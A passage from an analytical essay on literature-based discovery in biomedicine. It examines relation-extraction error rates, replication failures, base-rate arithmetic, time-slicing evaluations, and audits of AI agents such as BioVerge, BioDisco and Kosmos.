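SemRep, from the US National Library of Medicine, is the standard tool for extracting relations from abstracts. It uses hand-written rules to match each noun phrase to an entry in a medical thesaurus, find words that signal a relation, such as "treat" or "result from", and identify which phrase is the subject and which is the object. Many discovery programs start from a public database of about 98 million relations that SemRep has extracted from 29 million abstracts.

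In *Broad-coverage biomedical relation extraction with SemRep*, Kilicoglu, Rosemblat and colleagues (2020) tested SemRep on 500 randomly selected sentences in which people had marked 1,371 relations. Of the relations it extracted, 55 percent matched the human marking exactly, and 69 percent matched when the researchers accepted near-equivalent terms and allowed for mistakes in the marking. By either standard, SemRep missed more than half of the relations in the sentences. On the narrower task of finding chemicals that cause diseases, its precision was 90 percent, but it found only 24 percent of the links. Earlier tests on particular kinds of sentence had given precisions between 59 and 96 percent, so no single error rate applies to every premise.

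The largest group of errors, 27 percent, came from matching words to the wrong meaning. The thesaurus includes "Best" as an eye disease and "Favor" as a brand of supplement, so SemRep needs a list of several hundred such meanings to ignore. In an example from Preiss and Stevenson, "cold" can mean either the common cold or chronic obstructive lung disease. Mechanical ventilators treat the lung disease and rhinoviruses cause the common cold, so a program that confuses the two will connect ventilators to rhinoviruses.

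A program can also find a real link but get its direction or sign wrong. A single wrong sign can lead it to propose a drug as a treatment for a disease that the drug would be expected to worsen. Chen and Sharp (2004), in *Content-rich biological network constructed by mining PubMed abstracts*, hand-checked 100 links from Chilibot, an early program for drawing networks of genes and drugs, and confirmed that 96 had support in the text. Where one thing acted on another, Chilibot correctly identified which acted on which in 79.1 percent of cases, and whether the effect was to stimulate or inhibit in 74.4 percent. At the second rate, a chain of two links would have both signs right about 55 percent of the time.

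Both programs predate modern language models, which should misread far fewer sentences. But even a program that misread nothing would take in the papers' own errors, and replication studies suggest that these are common. In *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021) set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 high-impact cancer papers. They completed only 50, from 23 papers, because the original reports often lacked details and some authors did not share data or materials. Of 97 replications of positive findings with numerical results, 39 (40 percent) succeeded on at least three of five criteria. The typical effect was 85 percent smaller than in the original.

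The success rate depends on how strict the standard is. The new effect pointed the same way as the old one in 79 percent of cases, but 50 percent would be expected by chance. Only 43 percent of the new effects were both in the same direction and statistically significant, compared with about 87 percent expected if the original results were accurate. Errington and colleagues stress that a failed replication does not prove the first result false, since the method may work only under narrow conditions. The 23 prominent cancer papers are also not a random sample of medicine. Still, other efforts cited by Errington and colleagues have done no better, with success rates of 25 percent at the drug company Bayer and 11 percent at Amgen, and only two of 12 replications clearly reproducing the original finding in a project on spinal cord injury.

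A much larger comparison covers claims closer to the premises that discovery programs use. In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) compared 51,292 published claims that a drug raises or lowers the activity of a human gene with data from experiments that robots ran on many types of cell. The claims and the experiments agreed on the direction of the effect 55.6 percent of the time, compared with 50.3 percent expected by chance. Agreement rose to 60.4 percent among effects that were consistent across cell types, doses and times.

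A drug may well raise a gene's activity in liver tissue and lower it in a line of cancer cells, so these figures do not mean that 40 percent of the papers are wrong. But a program that stores "drug X raises gene Y" and joins it to a paper about some other tissue assumes that the effect is general, and that assumption was often wrong here.

A two-step chain depends on both of its premises being sound. Suppose, for illustration, that a program reads a relation correctly 69 percent of the time and that 40 percent of the findings would replicate. Each premise is then sound with probability 0.69 × 0.40, or about 28 percent. If the errors are independent, both are sound with probability 0.28 × 0.28, or about 8 percent. Even if the program read every relation correctly, this would rise only to 16 percent. With more generous assumptions of 95 percent for reading and 80 percent for replication, both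 premises would be sound about 58 percent of the time.

None of these is the probability that A affects C. Two premises can each be sound and still not combine to support the conclusion, as with the drugs in CAST. A connection can also be true even when the argument for it is worthless, as with fish oil and the set of teeth.

### Why many linking terms may add little

A good candidate has more than one linking term, so it may be more likely to hold up than any single chain suggests. If ten linking terms each gave an 8 percent chance of a sound chain, and those chances were independent, at least one chain would be sound more than half the time. That result depends heavily on the chances being independent.

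Some linking terms are the same thing under different names. After merging synonyms, Preiss and colleagues found that the terms joining Raynaud's to fish oil included acetylsalicylic acid, Measurin and Ecotrin, which are all aspirin. Other linking terms have different names but come from one study that measured ten things in the blood of the same few patients. If all the links from A come from such a study, and there is a 60 percent chance that a flaw spoiled every measurement, the chance that at least one chain is sound is at most 40 percent, however many linking terms the program lists.

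Heavily studied subjects accumulate links of every kind, so a high count of linking terms may also reflect only the amount of research. SemRep's relations gave 331 linking terms between Alzheimer's disease and oestrogen and 47 between migraine and magnesium, but the case for oestrogen was not necessarily seven times as strong. In Chen and Sharp's gene networks, the number of abstracts about a gene accounted for 76 percent of the variation in how many connections it had.

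A premise is more reliable when more papers support it, provided that different people wrote them. In the data of Danchev and colleagues, 89 percent of the claims had only one supporting paper, and these matched the robots' results 19 percent more often than chance would predict. The claims with the strongest support, which averaged nearly seven papers each, matched 45.5 percent more often than chance. But papers with an author in common agreed with each other 98.9 percent of the time, compared with 88.9 percent for papers by separate teams. Shared methods and expectations probably explain some of that extra agreement, because claims from overlapping groups of authors were less likely to match the robots' results. The odds of a match were about six times higher for the most independent sets of papers than for the least independent.

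Separate teams can still share a bias. About 93 percent of the published findings on these drugs and genes agreed on the direction of the effect, while only 41 percent of the effects in the robots' data were consistent across conditions. Danchev and colleagues caution that the two figures measure different things. They suspect that scientists tend not to publish results that contradict earlier papers. If so, a program will find several papers supporting a premise and none against it, and even an agent that searches carefully for contrary evidence will find none.

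### From the base rate to precision

Whatever the candidates are, somebody has to test them, and the test will make mistakes of its own. Its sensitivity is the share of true candidates that it passes, and its false-positive rate is the share of false candidates that it wrongly passes. Precision, the share of passed candidates that are true, depends on both of these and on the base rate:

precision = (base rate × sensitivity) / [base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate]

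Nobody knows the true base rate, so these numbers are illustrative. Suppose 10 of 10,000 candidate connections are true, and a test has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a false-positive rate of 5 percent. The test passes 8 of the 10 true candidates and about 500 of the 9,990 false ones. Of the roughly 508 that pass, 8 are true, so the precision is 1.6 percent.

This is a good test, because it raises the share of true candidates from one in 1,000 to about one in 63. But for half of the candidates that pass a single round to be true, the test would have to pass no more than about one in every 1,250 false candidates.

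A second test of the same quality, with errors independent of the first, keeps 6.4 of the 8 true candidates on average and cuts the 500 false ones to about 25, which raises precision to about 20 percent. A third test raises it to 80 percent but leaves only about five of the original ten true candidates. The calculation is easier with odds, because each such test multiplies the odds that a candidate is true by 0.80 / 0.05, or 16. The odds start at 1 to 999 and rise to 16 to 999 after one test, 256 to 999 after two, and 4,096 to 999 after three.

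The table gives the precision after one, two and three independent tests of this quality, for four illustrative base rates.

| Base rate | One test | Two tests | Three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 64% | 97% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 14% | 72% | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 20% | 80% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.08% | 1.3% | 17% |

The lowest base rate is close to the rate Preiss and colleagues found when they compared their abstract-based pairs with later papers. At that rate, a candidate connection that passes three good tests is still probably false.

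All the figures in the table also depend on the tests being independent, which is hard to arrange. If the first test is a language model that judges whether a connection is plausible, and the second is another model that learned from much the same papers, a false candidate that passes the first will often pass the second. If the second model passes half of the 500 remaining false candidates, instead of 5 percent, about 250 are left and precision reaches only 2.5 percent. A third model would probably help even less. A test that uses a different kind of evidence, such as patient records or an experiment, is far more useful than its error rate suggests, because it is less likely to repeat the same mistakes.

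The other way to improve precision is to start from a better base rate, and Swanson seems to have done so. According to *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?*, he had Raynaud's syndrome himself and often suffered from migraines. His third well-known proposal linked endurance sport to atrial fibrillation, and he was a keen runner with that condition. The essay concludes that his method is best understood as gathering evidence for a hunch after the fact. That is a fair objection to calling it automatic discovery, but the practice is sound because a person who knows a disease well can dismiss most of the candidates before testing. If one in ten of such a person's hunches is right, a hunch that passes a single test of the kind described above is more likely true than false. Swanson's successes are therefore a poor guide to what a program will find when it starts from every pair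 of terms in the literature.

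## Tests against the later literature

Researchers can test how often a program's proposals prove correct by giving it only papers from before some date, then comparing its proposals with what scientists published afterwards. This is cheap because it needs no laboratory or patients. Some of these tests check for a single famous discovery, while others score every proposal on the program's list.

### Finding fish oil a second time

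For most of the field's history, the standard test has been to reproduce Swanson's own discoveries. Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt (2008), in *Evaluation of Literature-Based Discovery Systems*, list six connections that he and Smalheiser published. They describe a series of teams that used programs to look for some of these in papers from before the original discovery. The most extensive attempt recovered five. The test is convenient because Swanson's papers give the date, the answer and the linking terms.

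But the testers know the answer too. *Literature-Related Discovery* (Kostoff, Block and colleagues, 2007) describes an early test of this kind, which Gordon and Lindsay ran in 1996. Gordon and Lindsay collected the records on Raynaud's from 1983 to 1985 and counted the words and phrases in them. They grouped the frequent terms that concerned blood, counted again within those records, and chose to pursue blood viscosity. Then they retrieved the papers on blood viscosity and counted a third time. Fish oil and its fatty acid EPA were among the frequent terms that could be treatments, and Gordon and Lindsay concluded that they had replicated Swanson's finding.

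Kostoff and colleagues object that blood viscosity ranked high in the counts but not first, and that Gordon and Lindsay could have chosen many other concepts just as logically. Nothing suggests that Gordon and Lindsay would have picked viscosity if they hadn't known where it led. Suppose that 20 linking terms looked equally promising and that each led to 20 possible treatments. A researcher who already knew the answer could follow one term and find fish oil on a list of 20, but one who didn't would have to follow all 20 terms and would end up with as many as 400 candidates.

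They also object that the result is weaker than Swanson's, because he proposed fish oil as his leading candidate, whereas Gordon and Lindsay showed only that it was one of many. I think both objections are right, and the second applies to any program that reports success because fish oil appears somewhere on its list.

The same pair later tried to recover Swanson's link between migraine and magnesium. *Emerging approaches in literature-based discovery* (Sebastian, Siew and Orimaye, 2017) reports that the pair removed several highly ranked linking terms because they knew these would not lead to magnesium. Another method, which represents words as lists of numbers, had trouble finding fish oil. A successor did better only when users steered the search with a term such as "platelet".

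Developers can also introduce hindsight less visibly, by adjusting a program's settings until fish oil ranks higher. *Neural networks for open and closed Literature-based Discovery* warns that methods tuned to a handful of known discoveries may not work on others. Moreau (2023), in *Literature-based discovery*, points out that clinical trials use blinding to stop researchers' expectations from influencing the result, and that nobody would accept a trial with only a few patients as conclusive.

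Even a genuine rediscovery does not show whether a system's other suggestions are any good. Kostoff and colleagues, who doubt that the fish oil idea was new in 1986, ran their own search of the literature Swanson had used. They read through about 270,000 phrases and found roughly 130 potential treatments for Raynaud's, including guar gum, benzoic acid and agar. A test that checks only for fish oil would give the same result whether the other candidates were good or useless.

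One remedy is to use more cases, which makes it harder to tune a program to a single answer. *LION LBD*, which describes a program for cancer research, considered Swanson's cases too few and too dated. It searched leading journals from 2006 to 2016 for discoveries that formed a three-step causal chain, and began with 50 candidates. But every case is a successful discovery, so the test cannot measure how often the program proposes something false.

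### How time-slicing works

Time-slicing scores the whole list of candidates. BITOLA's developers tried an early version on multiple sclerosis, with papers from 1990 to 1995 as the past and 1996 to 1999 as the future. Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt then developed the method with their own program, LitLinker (described in Yetisgen-Yildiz 2006), which ranks candidates by how many linking terms connect them to the starting term.

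One test gave LitLinker only papers published before 1 January 2004. For Alzheimer's disease, migraine and schizophrenia, it listed chemicals, drugs and genes that had never appeared in a paper with the disease. The answer key was every chemical, drug or gene that first appeared with the disease in the following 21 months. A later test used ten randomly selected diseases and 31 months of later papers. No expert has to mark the answers, so anyone can repeat the test for as many diseases as they like. It can also show differences between programs that both find the fish oil connection. *A new evaluation methodology for literature-based discovery systems* (2009) used this approach to compare the ranking methods of existing systems.

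The usual scores are precision and recall among the first k candidates on the list:

precision at k = (answer-key terms among the first k) / k

recall at k = (answer-key terms among the first k) / (all terms in the answer key)

Suppose a disease has 10,000 candidates, of which 200 are in the answer key, and the program's first 50 include 15 of those 200. Precision at 50 is 15 / 50, or 30 percent, and recall at 50 is 15 / 200, or 7.5 percent. Reading further down the list raises recall and usually lowers precision. Precision here is the share of the candidates read that are in the answer key, not the share that are true.

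Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt also compared their results with chance. If a program picks k candidates at random from m, of which n are in the answer key, the probability that exactly i of its picks are in the key is

p(i) = C(n, i) × C(m − n, k − i) / C(m, k)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. In the example, a random list of 50 would contain one answer-key term on average, and the probability of 15 or more is less than one in a trillion. So the program has clearly learned something, though it may not be anything about the disease.

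### What a match with a later paper means

Moreau argues that most of the pairs in such an answer key are not real discoveries. For example, the Ebola virus and professional burnout appear together in MEDLINE, as do Alzheimer's disease and "elderly", so a program that predicted either pair would get credit for it.

A later paper may count as a success even if it refutes the proposal. If a program in 1985 had proposed flecainide to prevent sudden death after a heart attack, and no paper had yet mentioned the two together, the first report of CAST would have counted as a success, although it found that patients on such drugs died more often. A paper can also match without adding any evidence. With a cut-off at the end of 1985, Swanson's own article proposing the link between fish oil and Raynaud's would count as confirming it.

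The test can also count a true connection as false if nobody publishes on it in time. Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt therefore call the measured precision a lower bound, since some of the apparent mistakes may turn out to be discoveries. It is a lower bound on the share of proposed pairs that will ever appear in print, but not necessarily on the share that are true, because some of the matches are false or trivial and nobody knows which error is larger.

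Requiring several later papers removes some accidental pairs but can also count correct predictions as wrong. Katukuri, Xie and colleagues (2012), in *Hypotheses generation as supervised link discovery with automated class labeling*, trained a program on pairs of concepts that no paper had mentioned together between 1991 and 1995. In one version of their test, a pair counted as a real link if it appeared in at least four papers between 1996 and 2000. They set aside pairs with two or three papers as "emerging" and counted those with one or none as non-links. A genuine discovery reported in only one paper by 2000 would therefore count against a program that predicted it.

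The program classified 67.5 percent of pairs correctly in that version, 73.4 percent when a pair needed ten papers to count as a real link, and 76.2 percent in the best version. Before training, Katukuri and colleagues had thinned out the non-links, which outnumbered the links by about ten to one at the four-paper threshold and fifty to one at the ten-paper threshold. Without the thinning, a program that always output "no link" would have been right 91 percent of the time at the four-paper threshold and 98 percent at the ten-paper threshold, so the accuracy figures are a poor guide to how the program would perform in a search of the whole literature.

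One successful prediction linked prostate cancer to a protein called NF-κB inhibitor alpha. The two appeared together in no papers from 1991 to 1995, in 15 over the next five years and in 42 over the five after that. But the program's six strongest chains linking the two included one through messenger RNA and another through ATP, which are present in every living cell. Although the prediction about future publications was correct, the chains behind it would not have helped a scientist decide whether to study the protein.

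### Predicting from popularity alone

A new paper about a disease is more likely to mention a famous gene than an obscure one, whatever the biology. A program can exploit this without any knowledge of medicine by using a formula that Katukuri and colleagues call preferential attachment:

score(A, C) = (number of terms linked to A) × (number of terms linked to C)

In a search that starts from one disease, A is the same for every candidate, so the formula ranks candidates by how many links they have. It therefore produces the same list for migraine as for multiple sclerosis, apart from terms already linked to the disease.

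Such a list can still score well. In the earlier example, suppose that 120 of the 200 answer-key terms are among the 500 most-studied candidates. Fifty terms picked at random from those 500 would include 12 answer-key terms on average, a precision of 24 percent. The program's 15 looked extraordinary compared with the one expected from a random list, but it is only three more than the popularity list's average, a difference that could easily be luck.

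A fair test therefore needs a baseline that predicts from popularity alone. Katukuri and colleagues included popularity among the features available to their program but did not report how well it predicted by itself. They gained about two percentage points of accuracy from a measure of how many authors had written about both concepts, reasoning that two distant concepts may become linked because enough researchers know both. This is a sensible way to predict publications, but it has nothing to do with whether A affects C.

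Some of the best scores in the field may depend heavily on popularity. *Indirect association and ranking hypotheses for literature based discovery* tested ranking methods on pairs that later appeared in print, mixed with noise pairs. The score is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen real pair above a randomly chosen noise pair, so guessing gives about 0.5. Counting linking terms, one of the oldest methods in the field, scored 0.883, and 0.909 when the real pairs came from highly cited papers. The best of the other methods scored 0.907 and 0.925. An earlier system by another team had scored 0.834 and 0.874, lower than counting linking terms in both cases.

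Heavily studied terms have more linking terms, so part of the 0.883 probably reflects popularity, but how much is unknown. A tester could find out by matching each real pair with a false pair whose terms appear in equally many papers. Judging pairs by popularity alone would then do no better than guessing, which scores 0.5, so anything above that would have to come from something else.

A score of 0.88 is also less impressive than it sounds. A test with that score might pass 80 percent of real pairs and 20 percent of noise pairs. If one in 1,000 pairs tested is real, only 0.4 percent of the pairs that pass are real.

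### Leakage through training data

Leakage occurs when information from after the cut-off reaches the system being tested. With a program like LitLinker, keeping later papers out of its database prevents most leakage. But a language model has been trained on a large part of the internet before the test begins, and nobody can take a particular paper out of it. Any current model will have been trained on many accounts of Swanson's work, so if it proposes fish oil for Raynaud's, this is no evidence that it can discover anything.

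Testers need a model whose training data ended before the test papers appeared, and they need to block later papers from any search tool it uses. Even then, some information can get through. A finding published in a journal in January 2024 may have been online as a preprint the previous summer. Clinical trial registries also list which drug a team plans to test against which disease, often years before the results. A model's training data could therefore include evidence that researchers thought a drug worth testing for a disease, even if it didn't include whether the drug worked.

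These precautions leave testers with less literature to use for newer models, because less has appeared since their training ended and other scientists have had less time to check its findings. Testers can get a longer record only by using an older model. The two tests described next, both from 2025, used models far behind those in current agents, so their scores are a poor guide to what today's systems can do. Their designs are still worth studying, because a better model would not fix the faults in them.

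### BioVerge

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BioVerge*, built a test around diabetes, using relations that a program called PubTator3 had extracted from medical papers. The 10.6 million relations from before 1 January 2024, drawn from 8.9 million papers, formed a knowledge base that the agent could search. The 177 test questions came from relations that first appeared during 2024 in highly ranked journals. Each question named two things, such as heavy metals and diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina caused by diabetes), and the agent had to say how they were related and explain why.

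The agent worked in two stages. The first proposed a relation, and the second searched for evidence, criticised the proposal and scored it out of 100. The agent tried again until the score reached a set threshold. In one version the two stages shared a memory, and in another they were separate agents. All versions ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that Yang and colleagues chose partly for its cost and partly to limit leakage. The baselines used the same model without the cycle of proposal and criticism.

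| Method | Relation matched the answer key |
|---|---|
| Model given relevant abstracts | 43.4% |
| Best agent with shared memory | 38.4% |
| Model reasoning with no sources | 36.7% |
| Model given relevant stored relations | 32.2% |
| Best pair of separate agents | 26.0% |

The agent scored five percentage points lower than a model that was given some abstracts, but with 177 questions, chance could explain the gap. Still, the table gives no reason to think that the agent's extra work helped. Yang and colleagues report that self-criticism raised the agent's score from 33.9 to 38.4 percent, but chance could also explain that gain.

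The agent's scores for its own work were not a good guide either. When Yang and colleagues raised the score required for stopping from 50 to 90, the agent's accuracy fell from 38.4 to 31.1 percent, and that of the pair of separate agents fell from 26.0 to 17.5 percent.

All of these scores should be compared with random guessing, which Yang and colleagues did not include among their baselines. Their rules limit which relations can link each pair of categories. With "associate" excluded, as it was in the agent's instructions, a chemical can only "treat" or "cause" a disease, and other pairs allow two to four answers. Someone who knew the rules and guessed at random would therefore get between a quarter and a half of the questions right, depending on the mix of pairs, and every score in the table falls within that range.

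The heavy metals example shows that the agent could accept its own hypothesis on weak evidence. It found nothing in the knowledge base linking heavy metals to diabetic retinopathy, so it proposed that they cause the disease through oxidative stress (chemical damage from reactive forms of oxygen) and inflammation. It then looked for support and found five papers on heavy metals and oxidative stress. Judging by their titles, there was one each on cancer, kidney damage, a species of worm, an alga and herbal antioxidants, and none on the eye. The agent called the hypothesis plausible and novel and gave it 75 out of 100.

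BioVerge also scores novelty, the percentage of proposed relations that are absent from the knowledge base. The agents scored 98 to 100 percent, but this means little because Yang and colleagues chose questions whose answers were absent from the knowledge base. Even the model with no sources scored 94 percent.

### BioDisco

In *BioDisco*, Ke, George and colleagues (2025) tested a system in which several agents search papers and a database of medical relations, and propose, criticise and revise hypotheses. In their first test, they gave it the background to 134 hypotheses from papers published in August 2023 and compared its proposals with the originals. They limited its PubMed searches to papers up to December 2022. The database dated from April 2022, and the underlying model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had training data up to September 2021. This is a strong guard against leakage, because the model's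 training data ended almost two years before the test papers were published.

The comparison itself was weaker. A separate program rated how similar two sentences are in meaning, with identical sentences scoring 1. The median similarity between BioDisco's hypotheses and the published ones was 0.68, compared with 0.34 between published hypotheses on unrelated topics. But BioDisco had been given the topic, and almost any sensible sentence about it should score higher than one about something else. A better control would be a wrong hypothesis on the same topic. This kind of measure may rate "the drug raises the protein" and "the drug lowers the protein" as similar because they share nearly every word.

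The second test did depend on direction. It used 300 pairs from a benchmark called TruthHypo, each linking a gene to a chemical, a disease or another gene. BioDisco wrote a hypothesis about each pair, and another agent judged whether the text implied a positive or a negative relation. The answer was correct for 90 percent of the chemical–gene pairs, 83 percent of the gene–gene pairs and 82 percent of the disease–gene pairs, well above the roughly 50 percent expected from guessing between two answers. These scores are also much higher than those of BioVerge's agents, but the two sets are not comparable because the questions, the models and the number of possible answers differed.

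Protection against leakage was also weaker here. Ke and colleagues describe the TruthHypo pairs as coming from literature published after 2024, and they let BioDisco search PubMed up to December 2024. Unless otherwise stated, their agents ran on GPT-4.1, which has training data up to June 2024. These cutoffs prevent leakage if every pair first appeared in 2025 or later. If a pair came from a 2024 paper, the search could have found it, and the model's training data may have included it.

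In a worked example from the same paper, Ke and colleagues asked BioDisco about the role of the gene GPR153 in injured blood vessels. The system generated the hypothesis that GPR153 increases the activity of inflammatory genes in the vessels' muscle cells and so thickens the vessel wall. Its literature search returned a 2025 paper reporting that GPR153 promotes inflammatory genes in those cells. BioDisco's critic agent still gave the hypothesis 4 out of 5 for novelty because it added a particular signalling pathway.

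TruthHypo also contains pairs with no relation, but Ke and colleagues left them out because they had designed BioDisco to propose relationships, not to confirm their absence. BioVerge has no such pairs either. In both tests, the system received a pair that a later paper had linked and only had to say how the two were related. A scientist with a list of machine-made proposals must first work out whether each pair is linked at all, and most pairs on a long list will not be. BioDisco's results of 82 to 90 percent therefore cannot show whether it would write an equally confident paragraph about an unrelated pair, such as the Ebola virus and professional burnout.

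Testers could measure a false-positive rate by adding false pairs matched for popularity. *SKiM-GPT*, which uses a language model to evaluate connections proposed by an older kind of search, needs the same check. The answer key would still be a record of what scientists chose to publish. Ke and colleagues acknowledge that such tests count a hypothesis as good if it matches a future paper, even though a hypothesis can be worth testing and turn out to be wrong.

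## What experts find when they check AI-written syntheses

A match between an AI's claim and a later paper is weak evidence that the AI reasoned well. To judge the reasoning, someone has to read the argument, repeat the analysis and check the literature. Experts can also judge whether an idea is new, although they disagree about what "new" means.

### The audit of Kosmos

Mitchener and colleagues, who built Kosmos, had scientists check 102 statements from three of its reports. They first sorted the statements by whether they came from data analysis, came from the literature, or interpreted the two together. The last group, called synthesis statements, is the closest in the audit to proposed connections. A scientist marked a statement "supported" after reproducing it or finding support for it in the literature, and "refuted" if the check gave a different result. The scientists could not see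 Kosmos's code or the papers it had cited.

| Kind of statement | Supported | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74–92% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64–92% |
| Synthesis | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36–77% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 71–86% |

Mitchener and colleagues report the percentages, which imply these counts. The intervals come from a standard formula for small samples and show roughly which underlying rates would fit the results. For synthesis statements, that range is about a third to three quarters. There is stronger evidence that synthesis statements are less reliable than the other two kinds. If Kosmos were equally reliable on all three, a gap this wide would arise by chance only about 2 percent of the time. Both calculations treat the statements as independent, but statements from one report can share a mistake, so the true uncertainty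 is larger.

Mitchener and colleagues suspect that Kosmos confuses statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones, and the evaluators noticed that it tends to overstate its claims. But even if Kosmos drew every inference perfectly, a synthesis would be less reliable than the statements it combines, because an error in any of them can make it wrong. If a synthesis rests on one data statement and one literature statement, and their errors are independent, both are right about 70 percent of the time (0.855 × 0.821). That figure is within the interval for synthesis statements, so the audit cannot show how much extra error comes from combining them.

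Hiding the code and citations was a good choice because it made the scientists do their own checking. But it also meant that the audit did not test whether Kosmos reported its sources accurately, so a statement could pass with the wrong paper cited beside it. A statement rated "supported" could still be false, because repeating an analysis on the same data checks the arithmetic but does not reveal faults in the measurements.

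Two other features of the evaluation probably helped Kosmos. When scientists initially answered "unsure" because a statement was badly worded or incomplete, Mitchener and colleagues clarified it and asked again, so the scientists judged some statements in a clearer form than an ordinary reader would see. Mitchener and colleagues also chose the three reports themselves, describing them as representative.

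Each discovery that Kosmos describes contains about 25 claims, so at an overall accuracy rate of 79 percent, about five would be wrong on average, and the reader doesn't know which five. If errors were independent, all 25 claims would be right in about one in 300 discoveries. Some errors will be in harmless details, while others will be in premises that the whole argument needs. Mitchener and colleagues say that no automated method can reliably judge whether a claim is accurate, new and significant, so scientists who know the field have to check.

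### When the citations are right and the conclusion is wrong

In one run, Kosmos investigated why neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a region that Alzheimer's disease damages early, are so vulnerable. It used data on gene activity in brain cells from mice of different ages and found that genes for flippases became less active in these neurons as the mice aged. Flippases are enzymes that keep certain fatty molecules, including phosphatidylserine, on the inner side of a cell's membrane. Earlier research had established that phosphatidylserine on the outside of a cell signals the brain's immune cells to engulf that cell. Kosmos proposed that ageing neurons lose their flippases and expose phosphatidylserine, and that immune cells then engulf them.

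Both premises may well be right, and Kosmos also found that genes involved in engulfing were more active in the immune cells. But gene activity does not show where the phosphatidylserine was, or whether immune cells had engulfed any neurons. The old neurons may still have had enough flippase to keep phosphatidylserine inside. A reader could confirm every citation and every line of code without learning whether the steps between the premises and the conclusion occurred.

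In *Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation*, Xiong, Xie and colleagues (2025) measure how well support for the steps predicts a correct conclusion. They built TruthHypo, the benchmark that supplied the pairs for BioDisco's second test. The full version has 2,024 pairs, each joining a gene to a chemical, a disease or another gene. The model must decide whether the relation is positive, negative or absent. A third of the pairs have no recorded relation, so the test can detect a model that predicts links too often. Some of those pairs may have a link that nobody has found yet.

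The linked pairs come from papers that appeared from 2024 onwards, so BioDisco's search may have found some of the answers in print.

Xiong and colleagues tested four models whose training data ended before 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, getting 61.8 percent of the pairs right from memory and 67.0 percent when it also had older abstracts and a database of known relations. Always giving the most common answer for each type of pair would score 41 percent. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 39.6 percent with the same abstracts and database.

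Deciding only whether a pair was linked should have been easier. Xiong and colleagues scored this with a measure that combines precision and recall. A program that called every pair "linked" would get 80 out of 100. From memory, GPT-4o scored between 72 and 81, depending on the type of pair, which is no better than that program. With the abstracts and the database, it scored between 83 and 90. Newer models should do better on both tasks, but a model can score high on this measure and still be poor at rejecting false pairs.

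Xiong and colleagues also checked the models' reasoning. Their method splits an explanation into single claims, retrieves abstracts and known relations for each one, and has a language model judge whether these fully support it. The result is a groundedness score:

groundedness = supported claims / all claims

When GPT-4o mini had both the abstracts and the database, 79 to 87 percent of its claims had support, depending on the type of pair, but only 58 to 61 percent of its conclusions were right. Its reasoning was best supported on the disease–gene pairs, where its accuracy was lowest.

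Groundedness is still worth measuring. Choosing the best-grounded of five answers raised GPT-4o mini's average accuracy from 59.9 to 63.4 percent. For chemical–gene pairs, accuracy rose from 61 percent overall to 73 percent among answers with groundedness above 80 percent, but more than a quarter of those well-grounded answers were still wrong. The argument for giving flecainide to heart attack survivors would have scored well for groundedness because both of its premises were true.

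### Kostoff's four checks for novelty

A sound proposal may still be old. Kostoff (2008), in *Where is the Discovery in Literature-Based Discovery?*, complains that researchers in the field put most of their effort into generating candidates and little into finding out whether somebody else had the idea first. He and his colleagues put each candidate through four checks:

1. **The problem literature.** They search for papers that mention both the disease and the proposed treatment. Kostoff regards Medline and the Science Citation Index, a database that records which papers cite which, as the bare minimum.
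2. **Citing papers.** They look through papers that cite the work on the treatment, in case one of them mentions the disease.
3. **Patents.** They search patents for the same combination, which is harder because patent claims are often very broad.
4. **Experts.** They ask specialists in the disease whether they have met the idea before, and specialists in the treatment whether it could plausibly extend to the disease.

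Only the question to the treatment specialists concerns whether the idea might work. A proposal can pass all the others and be false.

Kostoff tried the literature and patent searches on proposals that other researchers had published in 2004. Their program had suggested that curcumin, a substance in turmeric, might help with retinal diseases, inflammatory bowel disease and multiple sclerosis. The program used Medline's subject headings from November 2003. Kostoff also searched the text of the records and found all three ideas already in print. A June 2002 paper had linked curcumin to the treatment of multiple sclerosis, and five papers had cited that paper in the first half of 2003. A December 2002 paper had concluded that curcumin might treat inflammatory bowel disease, and another paper from 2002 had suggested it for diabetic retinopathy.

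The subject headings were partly at fault. There are only about 22,500 of them, which makes a search manageable, but the indexers who assign them sometimes leave one out. A missing heading can hide the paper that disproves a claim of novelty, though it hardly matters to someone who wants a few good papers on a disease.

The curcumin proposals were not new, but the earlier papers make them more credible because other scientists had reached the same ideas independently. An overseer who finds earlier papers on a proposal also has some evidence to read.

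### Was the fish oil idea new?

Kostoff and colleagues make the same objection to the field's most famous discovery. By 1985, many teams had measured fish oil's effects on blood viscosity and platelets, and Kostoff and colleagues find it hard to believe that none of them thought of Raynaud's. Their main evidence is a 1984 paper by Woodcock and colleagues, "Beneficial effect of fish oil on blood viscosity in peripheral vascular disease", which concluded that the changes in the blood might help to treat established arterial disease. Peripheral vascular disease covers disorders of the blood vessels outside the heart and brain, and many hospitals list Raynaud's among them. On that definition, Woodcock and colleagues had linked fish oil, viscosity and Raynaud's two years before Swanson.

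However, neither that paper nor the others that Kostoff and colleagues quote mention Raynaud's. Their evidence for the classification is a guideline from 1998 and hospital websites, all later than Swanson's article. Even with a shared label, a treatment for arterial disease may not help Raynaud's, or the reverse, because arterial disease usually involves a lasting obstruction, whereas the vessels in Raynaud's narrow temporarily and reopen. Kostoff and colleagues also include fish oil among the examples they list from their own 130 or so potential discoveries for Raynaud's.

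Swanson (2008) does not mention Kostoff, but sets out a different standard for novelty in *Literature-Based Discovery? The Very Idea*, which appears in the same book as Kostoff's chapter. He counts a connection as new if nobody has stated it in print, even if scientists already knew it. He accepts that nobody can prove an idea new, because no search covers everything ever recorded, but he argues that a thorough search of the main databases is enough until someone finds an earlier statement.

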